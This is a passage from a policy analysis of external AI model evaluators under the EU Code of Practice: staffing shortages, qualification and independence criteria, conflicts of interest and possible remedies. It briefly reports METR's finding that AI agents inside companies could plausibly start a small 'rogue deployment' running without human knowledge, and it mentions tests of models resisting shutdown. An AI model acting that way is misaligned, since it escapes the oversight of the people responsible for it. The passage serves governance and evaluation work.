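| Middle | 8 | 3 | 3 | 72 | 39 |
| High | 15 | 4 | 4 | 240 | 131 |

Even the high figure is small compared with the number of people AI companies employ. On the same assumptions, METR's 27 technical staff could complete about 50 evaluations a year if they did nothing else. The main difficulty is therefore finding testers with the right expertise who are free when needed, rather than the total number of testers. METR's staff also do research and investigate incidents, and an expert on loss of control cannot simply switch to evaluating nerve-agent risks. Companies may also release models in the same month, so a team with enough capacity over a year can still be fully booked when a provider needs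 it.

The estimate is most likely to be too low for human uplift studies. These need recruitment, training and ethical review before they start, so four people could hardly run one in six weeks.

Scarcity may also mean that signatories find an evaluator but get less thorough tests. Evaluation teams must have adequate staffing, but under Appendix 3.4 a signatory may rely on an external evaluator's assurance that it has enough people. An evaluator with enough staff for three models could take on a fourth to avoid losing a client. The Model Report would then show an external evaluation for every risk, which would make the shortage harder to see.

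Europe is also only one source of demand for evaluators. California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Embedded work lasts longer than a test before release, so each assessor can serve fewer companies.

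### Why there are so few

Evaluators compete for staff with the companies whose models they test. Someone who can draw out an unfamiliar model's full hacking ability would be useful to any developer, and a developer can usually pay more than a charity. Staff also move from developers to evaluators. Curi mentions an Anthropic employee who recently left for METR, and cites AI companies and safety officials who describe the research community as small and close-knit. Such moves add to the evaluators' expertise but can create conflicts of interest, at least when the recruit would be testing a former employer's model.

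Stricter rules on independence reduce supply further. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, covering a range of priority risks. It would also exclude organisations that have other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. There are good reasons for both conditions, but the first increases demand for evaluators and the second rules out some of the firms best able to expand.

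For weapons, part of the relevant knowledge is classified. To judge whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent is dangerous, a tester needs to know which step most amateurs fail at. People who learned this in government service may be unable to put it in a test or explain it to the company that developed the model. They may also look unqualified, because the Code's indicative qualifications for evaluation teams include publications and published test methods. In its call for a workshop in January 2027, the European Commission asks how an assessment of evaluators' expertise could take confidential work into account.

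Computing costs are less of an obstacle during a commissioned test, since signatories must give the evaluators an adequate computing budget. But evaluators also need computing power and access to recent models between commissions, to develop new tests and practise drawing out a model's abilities. METR uses the companies' models for free for evaluations, research and engineering. A newcomer without such an arrangement would have to pay. Open Philanthropy, an American funder, warned in 2025 that third-party evaluators already faced significant limits on access and that rising security requirements would make access harder still.

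Income is also uncertain. A company that sells evaluations cannot know how many models will need them, because providers may claim an exemption, and a few weeks of work around each release hardly justifies hiring permanent staff. METR is funded by donations and does not accept providers' money, so more requests for tests would bring it more work but no more revenue. Soder and Oueslati's argument that a firm duty would attract new evaluators is therefore sound for commercial testers but weaker for charities, which can grow only if donors or governments pay.

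### Which risks are worst served

Qualified evaluators are scarcest for harmful manipulation. The tests are immature, and the Code's description of the risk stresses multi-turn conversations and people who do not realise they are being influenced. Measuring this properly may take thousands of participants and careful ethical safeguards. Academic researchers know how to run such experiments, but few organisations have both this skill and confidential access to an unreleased model.

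Qualified evaluators for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk are scarcer than they appear, because the Code treats the four fields as one risk. A virologist, for example, is of little help in judging advice on enriching uranium. Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, so a signatory whose model is strong in all four fields may need more than one team. For nuclear questions, the best team may be inside a government.

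Qualified evaluators should be easiest to find for cyber offence, because a large commercial security industry already employs people to break into systems. These people still have to learn how to test models. Booz Allen's head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary. Loss of control has well-known specialist organisations, but they are among those most interested in longer, embedded work. Apollo Research wrote in September 2026 that it had spent the previous couple of months moving towards such work.

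### What the AI Office can do about it

The AI Office's Network of Evaluators brings together research institutions, businesses and public bodies to improve methods for evaluating general-purpose models. For its workshop on 28 April 2025, organisations submitted evaluations for independent reviewers to judge against quality criteria. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that the Commission planned to use these peer reviews for an implementing act on how model evaluations must work, and planned no further workshops. The Commission has since held the July 2026 workshop on the subject and planned another for January.

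The Network can help evaluators improve, but it is not yet a register of evaluators that a provider could hire. According to the European Commission, its members are organisations that took part in the December 2024 or April 2025 workshop and agreed to join. A directory showing which risks each member can test and when it next has a team free would be more useful to providers, and would make false claims of scarcity easier to detect.

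The scoring system that the Office is developing for evaluators could serve a similar purpose. A provider could not easily claim that nobody was qualified if five organisations had good scores for the relevant risk. But if the Office sets the standard too high, fewer evaluators will qualify and providers will have an official reason to invoke the exemption. The Office would be wise to check how many teams would pass for each risk before applying the standard.

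The Office also buys expertise, and has contracted METR to support its methods for assessing loss of control. Contracts like this give evaluators some income that does not depend on the providers. But they also take up staff time that could go to tests before release, so they relieve the shortage only if the money leads to new hiring.

Small and medium-sized signatories, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may ask the Office for help with external evaluation. Under Appendix 3.5, the Office "may provide support or resources" but does not have to. The provision matters for a start-up that can afford to train a systemic-risk model but has no contacts among evaluators. It does little to ease the general shortage of evaluators, because most of the demand is likely to come from large companies that do not qualify.

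If the Office did the testing itself, it would rely on an evaluation unit that had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If all of them tested models full time at the rate assumed above, they could complete about 66 evaluations a year, slightly fewer than the middle scenario requires, and would have no time left for supervision. The Scientific Panel's role is to give opinions (Agence Europe, *European Commission sets up independent experts to support application of EU rules*), so it does not fill the gap. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. This would require many more people than the Office now has.

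### Government institutes and longer contracts

National institutes can help most with the risks that private evaluators find hardest to assess. They can employ people with security clearances, and their budgets do not depend on the developer. Appendix 3.5 does not prevent a public body that meets the criteria from acting as an external evaluator.

A provider cannot count on government institutes, though. An institute serves its own government's priorities and may have little reason to test a mid-sized European model when a new American one is about to appear. UK AISI, reporting on discussions in the institutes' international network, noted that evaluators must decide what to measure first because they have limited money, people and time. Scale AI argues that building test facilities inside government is costly, slow and unlikely to meet demand. The company has an obvious interest in that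 conclusion, but the size of the AI Office's unit suggests it is right about unmet demand.

The institutes can also help without running every test. In 2026 their network completed its first guidance on best practice, which UK AISI (2026) says supports the growing number of third-party evaluators. Shared methods and software reduce the cost of starting a new evaluation team, but they cannot supply specialists such as virologists. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a more ambitious plan, in which an independent body would accredit evaluators and fund them from pooled money, which could also protect their independence.

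Providers could act sooner by signing evaluators to contracts of two or three years instead of searching for one each time. With guaranteed work, a commercial evaluator or university group could hire and train a permanent team to test for harmful manipulation, which it could not justify for a single four-week test. Several signatories could pay for the same team, since the Code already encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. The AI Office could help by combining the release forecasts in signatories' frameworks and publishing how many evaluations it expects for each risk, without naming companies.

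## What criteria must an external evaluator meet?

An external evaluator must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, and appropriate information security. It must also be independent of the provider and agree to protect any of the provider's confidential information that it needs to see. Appendix 3.5 contains all of these requirements except independence, which comes from the Glossary's definition of "independent external". In 2026 the AI Office began developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, but the Office's published views are not binding.

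### Expertise and experience

Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators need "significant domain expertise for the systemic risk" and must be skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations. A toxicologist who has never tested a language model might take a vague answer as proof that the model lacks the knowledge. An AI engineer might get the model to explain how to make a nerve agent but be unable to tell whether the method would work. An organisation can put both people on one team. The Glossary also allows an individual to be an evaluator, but someone working alone would need both kinds of expertise.

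Appendix 3.5 does not specify how an evaluator can prove its expertise. Appendix 3.4, which covers evaluation teams in general, lists three indicative qualifications:

- A doctorate, peer-reviewed and recognised publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience, relevant to the risk.
- Having designed or developed a model evaluation method for the risk that is published, and either peer-reviewed or widely used.
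- Three years' work in a directly relevant field. If the field is new, equivalent experience can come from studying it or from working in a field with directly transferable knowledge.

The list applies to external evaluators as well as to the provider's own staff, because it covers "the teams responsible for conducting the model evaluations" and external evaluators must follow the whole of Appendix 3. But external evaluators have to meet a somewhat higher standard. Samwald and colleagues ask evaluation teams in general for technical expertise and "relevant" domain knowledge, whereas external evaluators need "significant" expertise and experience in model evaluation. Someone with a new doctorate in virology could join a provider's internal team as its biologist, but that doctorate alone would not qualify an outside organisation.

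Because the qualifications are only indicative, a signatory could appoint an evaluator with none of them if it had other good evidence of competence. This flexibility is most useful for new risks. Few people have spent three years testing whether models manipulate their users, but a psychologist who has run experiments on political advertising for many years has much of the necessary knowledge.

The indicative qualifications are also fairly weak evidence that an evaluator is good, even when the evaluator meets one of them. A published method may be out of date, and three years in a field do not guarantee the skill to draw out an unfamiliar model's abilities. A signatory could learn more from an evaluator's record in earlier tests, especially if the evaluator had found abilities that a provider's own staff missed. That record is not on the list, perhaps because much of it is confidential.

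### Security and confidentiality

Evaluators must have "appropriate internal and external information security protocols". The Code does not define "internal" and "external", which presumably refer to leaks by the evaluator's own staff and attacks from outside. The Glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so the protection an evaluator needs should depend on the information it holds.

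An evaluator that only sends prompts through an API needs to protect its transcripts, which can be dangerous if they contain working attack code. If the evaluator holds a copy of the model's parameters, the security standard for providers is a sensible guide. Providers must defend against attackers that include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million to spend. If the evaluator's defences were much weaker, such a group would attack the evaluator instead. A small organisation could hardly afford such defences, but it can avoid needing them by testing the model on the provider's computers instead of holding a copy.

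Individual testers may also have to pass a background check. Appendix 4.4 requires one for employees and contractors who might reasonably obtain access to unreleased parameters or to the systems that control that access, and Appendix 3.5 does not change this rule for external evaluators. A provider would have less reason to require a check for someone who only uses an API.

Evaluators must have agreed to protect commercially confidential information only "if they need access to such information". Suppose an evaluator refuses to sign a provider's contract that would keep every test result secret permanently, but promises to keep the model's architecture and training methods confidential. The evaluator arguably still meets the confidentiality requirement, because the fact that a model can help someone build a weapon is not a trade secret merely because it embarrasses the provider. If so, the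 provider would be wrong to describe the evaluator as unqualified in its Model Report.

### What "independent external" means

The Glossary defines "independent external" as a single term, covering a person or organisation with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be otherwise free from the signatory's control when it reaches conclusions or makes recommendations, "including through contractual safeguards and suitable conflict of interest policies".

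The Glossary also defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires. An evaluator therefore needs both contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy, even if its independence seems obvious. A famous professor who tests a model under an informal arrangement does not qualify. The Code does not specify what the safeguards must contain, but a contract could, for example, set a fee that does not depend on the result and prevent the provider from editing the report.

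The three kinds of dependence are not defined, but their ordinary meaning is reasonably clear. An evaluator is financially dependent if it could not survive without the provider's money. It is operationally dependent if it relies on the provider's staff, premises or software for its work in general, beyond what testing this model requires. It is dependent in its management if the provider appoints the people who run it.

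An evaluator can accept a fee for the evaluation without becoming financially dependent on the provider. The Code does not forbid providers to pay evaluators, and it requires providers to supply computing power and other resources. But it does not set a share of income above which an evaluator becomes dependent. EU law sets such a figure for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers. If one of these clients provides more than 15% of an auditor's total fees for three years in a row, the auditor must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. The AI Office could adopt this figure, though many evaluators are so small that a single contract would exceed it.

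The word "associates" is also unclear. In EU accounting law, a company's associates are firms over which it has significant influence. The law presumes such influence if the company holds at least 20% of a firm's votes. Under that definition, an evaluator may not depend on a firm in which the provider has a large stake, but it may depend on an investor that has a large stake in the provider. A broader meaning would better fit the Code's purpose, since an investor can lose a lot of money if an evaluation delays a release.

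The definition leaves several other ties open:

- **Past and future jobs.** The definition is in the present tense and sets no waiting period for people who recently worked for the provider or hope to do so soon. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises similar gaps in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent testing.
- **Competitors.** An evaluator that belongs to a rival company is independent of the signatory under the definition, although it could benefit if the model looked dangerous.
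- **Personal investments.** If the evaluator is an organisation, the definition applies to the organisation. A tester who owns shares in the provider is a matter for the conflict-of-interest policy.

A signatory could reject an evaluator with any of these ties for lacking a "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy. But signatories could disagree widely about what is suitable, so the AI Office has good reason to publish more detailed criteria.

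### The AI Office's scoring system

The Office started this work with a call for participants on 12 June 2026, which gave organisations and individuals nine days to apply for an online workshop. The European Commission wanted expert opinions on the independence and qualifications of evaluators that providers engage. Members of the Office's Network of Evaluators could apply by stating their membership, as long as they could show a focus on the subject.

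The Office presented its proposed requirements at the workshop on 15 July. According to the European Commission, the aim was to develop and communicate at least parts of a system for scoring evaluators. Under the system's criteria for qualifications and independence, evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence".

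These categories closely follow the Code, but "influence" is a stricter test than "dependence". A client that provides 5% of an evaluator's income may have some influence over the evaluator, even if the evaluator could survive without that income. If any financial influence were disqualifying, hardly any paid evaluator could pass. The Code's definition should take precedence because the Glossary defines the term for the whole chapter, and the Office may have paraphrased it loosely.

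Participants gave the proposal positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. The positive feedback is only modest evidence that the criteria are right, because some of the experts came from organisations that the Office might later score and so had an interest in criteria they could meet.

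The report gives only the Office's current views and does not amend the Code or bind providers, evaluators or courts. A signatory could still appoint an evaluator with a low score and argue that it meets the Code's requirements. That would be risky, because the Office developed the scores and also reviews the signatory's Model Report.

Each evaluator would need more than one score. Expertise varies by risk, so an organisation might score highly for cyber offence and poorly for biological weapons. Independence varies by provider, because an evaluator that depends on Google may have no ties to Mistral AI. Independence can also change with every new contract. The Office could therefore publish fairly stable scores for expertise in each risk, but would have to assess independence separately for each evaluation.

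Strength on one criterion also should not make up for failure on another. Suppose the Office scored evaluators from 1 to 5 on qualifications and on financial, managerial and operational independence. An evaluator scoring 5, 5, 5 and 1 would average 4, while one scoring 3 on all four would average 3. If a 1 means that the evaluator cannot operate without the provider, the first evaluator fails the Code's definition despite its higher average. A minimum score for each criterion would exclude it.

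On 27 November the Office called for participants in another workshop, planned for January 2027, about evaluators who work inside providers. The European Commission refers to the July qualification criteria as a "baseline", which suggests it intends to keep them in some form. It also asks whether these embedded evaluators should have public qualification tiers, who could grade them, and whether they need cooling-off periods and rotation. The Commission also mentions drawing on providers' views, which it did not do in the July call.

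### Stricter independence for the Commission's own experts

The Act itself sets the conditions for two groups that the July workshop did not cover: members of the Scientific Panel and the independent experts whom the Commission can appoint to evaluate a model under Article 92. Article 68(2) requires panel members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI, to be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and to be able to work diligently, accurately and objectively. Article 92 applies the same conditions to the appointed experts. These experts may come from the panel, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* notes.

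These experts must therefore be independent of every provider, while an external evaluator only has to be independent of the provider whose model it tests. A consultant who earns most of her income from Google could in principle evaluate an OpenAI model under the Code but could not join the panel. The stricter rule makes sense because the panel advises on the whole market and can alert the Commission to a risk from any provider's model.

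In its call for panel members, the European Commission (2025) required candidates to be independent when they applied and throughout their term, so a panel member could hardly take paid work from a provider as an external evaluator during that time. The call also set a range of one to three nationals of each country in the European Economic Area, if suitable candidates were available. The Code has no nationality rule for external evaluators.

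The Commission also has more control over its own experts than over external evaluators. Panel members must publish a declaration of interests, and the AI Office can dismiss those who breach their duties, under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* page. The Code does not require external evaluators to publish their interests, and the Office can object to the signatory's choice of evaluator but cannot dismiss them.

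However, the Code is more specific about expertise. A panel member may be an expert in AI law or computer chips, but an external evaluator must know the particular risk and have experience evaluating models.

### Three possible evaluators

Suppose a provider is considering a different evaluator for each of three risks. All the details are invented.

| | Small non-profit | Security company | Government institute outside the EU |
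|---|---|---|---|
| Risk it would test for | Loss of control | Cyber offence | Chemical and biological |
| Staff | 12 | 400 | 150 |
| Annual income | €2 million, mostly donations | €60 million | €70 million from taxpayers |
| Income from this provider | €150,000 for the evaluation | €2 million for protecting its servers, €1 million for testing models | None |

**The non-profit** probably qualifies. Two of its researchers designed a widely used test of whether models resist being shut down, so it has relevant experience and one of the indicative qualifications. Its computers are not secure enough to hold the model's parameters, but it can work on the provider's machines.

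The fee is 7.5% of the non-profit's income, and the non-profit could manage without it. If the provider ordered four such evaluations a year, the fees would make up almost a quarter of the non-profit's income, and losing them would probably mean dismissing staff. The case that the non-profit is financially dependent would then be much stronger. The provider should also ask how the non-profit does the rest of its research. If all of that research relies on free access to the provider's models, the non-profit may be operationally dependent even though it receives little money.

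**The security company** is harder to judge. Its staff are good at breaking into computer networks, but the provider must check that the team also has experience in evaluating models. The company as a whole does not depend financially on the provider, which accounts for only 5% of its income. However, the provider pays €1 million of the €1.4 million that the company's AI testing department earns each year, so the department's manager has a strong reason to keep the provider happy.

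The Glossary's definition applies to the company as a legal person, so the company could meet it despite the department's position. Its conflict-of-interest policy should still address the problem, for example by having someone outside the department approve the findings. The policy should also prevent staff from testing safeguards they helped build. Working for the provider's competitors too does not make the company dependent on the provider, but the provider may reasonably want assurance that its secrets will not reach them.

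The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions for embedded evaluators would probably exclude this company because it also protects the provider's servers. Under the Code, which is more lenient, the company could be an acceptable evaluator if it had a separate team and a good policy. It may be one of the more capable candidates for evaluating cyber offence.

The government institute easily meets the financial independence criterion. Its staff include chemists and biologists with long experience in weapons defence, and it has tested several models. Much of that work is secret, so the provider may have to rely on the institute's description of it.

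The Code does not restrict external evaluators to the EU. Samwald and colleagues name the institutes' international network, which has members outside the EU, as a possible source of information on risks, if the AI Office endorses it for that purpose.

The institute's main difficulty is its duty to its own government. It can promise to protect trade secrets, but national law may oblige it to share information with ministers or intelligence agencies. The provider should find out about such duties before giving it access, and the contract should state them. The institute's government may also buy the provider's models or want a national company to succeed. The definition covers dependence on the provider and control by it, so a government's interest in the result does not disqualify the institute. But if that government relied on the provider's models to run its services, the AI Office would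 have reason to ask whether the institute was operationally independent.

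## Can an evaluator chosen and paid by the provider be independent?

An evaluator that a provider chooses and pays can publish findings the provider dislikes, but it has reasons not to. Studies of credit ratings and pollution audits have found that this arrangement can distort results. For AI evaluators, the evidence mostly shows an opportunity for bias, not bias itself. The main exception is METR's acknowledgment that its need for good relations with AI companies affected how it conducted and reported an assessment.

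Under the Code, the signatory looks for the evaluator, agrees the terms of access and normally pays for the work. It can choose a different evaluator next time. An evaluator can therefore meet the Code's requirement to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and still want to stay on good terms with it.

Suppose a provider pays an evaluator a fixed €200,000 to test a model, whatever the result, and may hire it for six more tests at the same price. If a harsh report would cut the evaluator's chance of getting that work from 90% to 60%, the report would cost the evaluator an expected €360,000, more than the fee for the first test. A ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove this incentive to write a milder report.

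### Payment

The clearest measurements of how much it matters who pays come from other industries. Credit rating agencies used to charge investors, but Moody's switched to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and the difference disappeared once both did.

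Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy on a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually above it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from paying auditors from a central pool.

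AI evaluators may be more honest than those auditors, especially if they went into the work because they worry about AI. But they also have more discretion. A pollution reading is a single number that someone else can measure again the next day, whereas a test of a model's hacking skills depends on many choices about prompts, tools and time. An evaluator could make each of these choices slightly in the provider's favor without writing anything false.

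Even a company that pays for its own evaluation may recognize the conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. This shows that the conflict is widely understood, but it doesn't show that Accenture's findings will be biased.

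METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by refusing AI companies' money. For its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, it accepted only free tokens (the units in which companies measure model usage), which it used mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### The hope of future access

An evaluator that takes no money from a provider still needs the provider to give it access. The best evidence that this matters is METR's own account of a pilot in February and March 2026. The pilot examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it very hard to stop.

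In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the organisation explains that it depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project in several ways:

- Any company could withdraw without the public learning of it, up to the point where it approved the use of its non-public information.
- METR set a relatively high bar for objecting when companies wanted to remove something.
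- It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

These effects on the process and the text are real, but they are not evidence that METR changed its conclusions, which it says it stands by. Careful authors often leave out weak and marginal claims anyway. The option to withdraw silently is more serious, because it could bias the public record even if every published sentence is accurate. If four companies take part and the one with the worst results withdraws, readers see three fairly reassuring cases and do not know there was a fourth.

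METR has also disagreed with a company in public since then. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's view that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. An evaluator that wants to be invited back can evidently still dispute an important judgement, but one mild disagreement does not show that it would publish a finding that could stop a release.

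In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) answers "No", partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This fairly describes a voluntary arrangement. The Code improves on it slightly, since a signatory that drops one evaluator must normally find another and explain its choice to the AI Office. But an evaluator that is dropped has no right to return, so evaluators' incentives hardly change.

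### Other business

A firm that sells other services to a provider, or sells products built on the provider's models, risks that business as well as the evaluation contract when it writes a critical report. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Anthropic's Claude models. Accenture's evaluation work is probably small compared with that partnership.

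Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A firm of Accenture's size could easily meet these conditions, because it does not rely on any single client to stay in business. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter sets a stricter condition, which would exclude firms that have other significant business with the companies they evaluate. This better addresses the incentive to soften findings, though nothing published so far suggests that Accenture has done so.

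### Staff who move between evaluators and laboratories

In a post of 3 December 2026, Bak-Coleman gives three examples of personal ties between evaluators and the companies they evaluate. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A researcher who had advised OpenAI on persuasion risks later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o. A third person left OpenAI, joined METR and is credited in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI.

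The first case is the most troubling because the person could still gain from the company. Someone who has left a company may feel loyal to it or resent it, and may also know where to look for problems. None of the three cases shows that a finding changed.

Social ties are harder to record. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if it were held to the standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audit. The comparison is useful, but a small organisation such as METR often cannot replace a conflicted staff member as easily as an audit firm with hundreds of partners can.

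### Shared donors and investors

In his first post, on 28 November, Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. He describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which then fund evaluators. Many of these charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long paid for research on catastrophic risks from AI. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluation organisation Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, at a university centre with effective altruist funding, and at a philanthropic organisation.

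These donors could push an evaluator toward either leniency or alarm. A donor with shares in Anthropic would lose money if an evaluation delayed the company's next model. But the same donor may fund evaluators out of fear that AI is dangerous, and might prefer alarming results. Curi reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, but those critics may not share Bak-Coleman's worry about leniency. The map is good evidence that the field is closely connected, but it cannot show a bias in either direction.

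Investments can also link an evaluator to a competitor of the provider it evaluates. Anthropic invested in the interpretability company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds its stake, it part-owns a company that examines its main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

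### Control over scope

A provider can also influence the result by deciding what the evaluator examines. For example, it might invite a skilled and honest team to test for jailbreaks but never ask it to test whether the model can work alone for days. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence objected at a Stanford workshop to companies writing and grading their own tests, much as Soder and Oueslati do. If a company hires an outsider to run its own test, it still decides what the test covers. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, therefore treat the development of tests as a separate question, though they note that the line between developing and conducting them is sometimes blurred.

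A provider's control over scope can extend to the published evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. This reason is plausible, and the redactions are not evidence of a biased conclusion. But readers have to take the conclusion largely on trust, so they have more reason to care about the evaluator's independence.

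### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's attempt to define independence. The Forum published it on 4 December 2025 as a standard with a checklist, and METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to it. It also covers access and transparency. Its terms on independence, as Bak-Coleman quotes and describes them, combine a ban with duties to disclose:

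- **Control:** the provider must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts in general:** the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest that are relevant to the evaluation.
- **Competitors' stakes:** the evaluator must disclose any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in it.
- **Employment:** the checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or a direct competitor at the same time.

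A provider that owned the evaluator outright would control it. An ordinary fee would not give the provider control, but a contract that supplied most of the evaluator's income might. The Forum's letter is more explicit about payment and editing. It opposes any payment that depends on the findings and calls for funding that continues even if the company dislikes the result. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, subject only to limited redactions. The letter presents AEF-1 as one example of how to codify these demands.

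The letter links to three examples of early adoption: a mental health evaluation by Transluce, METR's Frontier Risk Report, and SecureBio's principles. In METR's pilot, the companies could redact their own non-public information but had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR describes this as a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

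Transluce chairs the Forum and METR helped write the standard, so early adoption is weak evidence that other evaluators will accept it. The Code does not require AEF-1, and the AI Office is working on its own criteria.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism and the replies

Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 is that an evaluator can have serious conflicts and still give the right answer to every specific question on the checklist. In his example, a man co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and leaves to start an evaluation organisation. Their father has invested in the company and funds the evaluator through his charity. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a much better paid job with new shares. The brother also fears that a harsh report would mean no job and no further invitations.

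He identifies gaps concerning recent employment, pending job offers, relatives, friends, colleagues, donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and future access. He adds that AEF-1 does not expressly prevent a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Other fields have closed some of these gaps. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before an author submitted a paper. Two American heart associations count ties to companies with competing products, and let panel members with such ties discuss the affected recommendations but not vote on them.

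The point about employment is the most convincing, and the checklist could address it simply by asking about employment over the past four years and any job talks in progress. A rule on donors would be harder to apply because a charity may not know what all its donors own, though it could ask the largest ones. No disclosure form can do much about evaluators' interest in future access, because almost all of them hope to be invited back and would answer the question the same way.

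Some people involved in the Forum responded to the first post by directing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He answered with the second post, and neither the Forum nor its members appear to have replied to it publicly by 5 December, two days later. They could base a reply on their existing documents. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broader than the checklist and could cover a job offer or a sister's shares. METR disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticises, though the checklist did not cover them. The Forum also concedes in its letter that its list of conditions is not comprehensive and that much more work is necessary.

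This reply has some merit. Readers know about several of these conflicts only because the evaluators disclosed them, which suggests that they were not trying to hide their ties. But a general duty lets the evaluator decide what is relevant. METR was probably more candid than many commercial firms would be, and a standard also has to work for less scrupulous firms.

Bak-Coleman also expects the reply that donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former employees have sold their shares. He answers that individual intentions matter less than the structure and how it looks from outside. He uses the test in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether publishing a conflict in full would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". By that test, the person in job talks should probably not have worked on the assessment. It is less clear that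 a reasonable outsider would dismiss everyone who has ever received effective altruist money, since that might exclude most people with the right skills.

### Possible remedies

| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a third party | A provider could not reward leniency with more work | Personal ties, and the provider's control over access |
| Pooled or public funding | The fee would not come directly from the company tested | The choice of evaluator, unless someone else assigns it |
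| Accreditation | Unqualified or badly conflicted evaluators could not take part | The provider could pick the most lenient accredited one |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | Evaluators would have less to gain from renewal or a job offer | The shortage of evaluators, which would get worse |
| Government institutes | The evaluator's income would not depend on providers | The government's own interests |

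The Federation of American Scientists' proposal, by Garcia and Siegel Singh, combines the first three. It calls for an American federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, oversee them and assign them to companies as a neutral intermediary. Industry fees would finance the system. Garcia and Siegel Singh compare this with the audits of public companies, where an independent board under government oversight accredits the auditors. They prefer private auditors under public supervision partly because they believe recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

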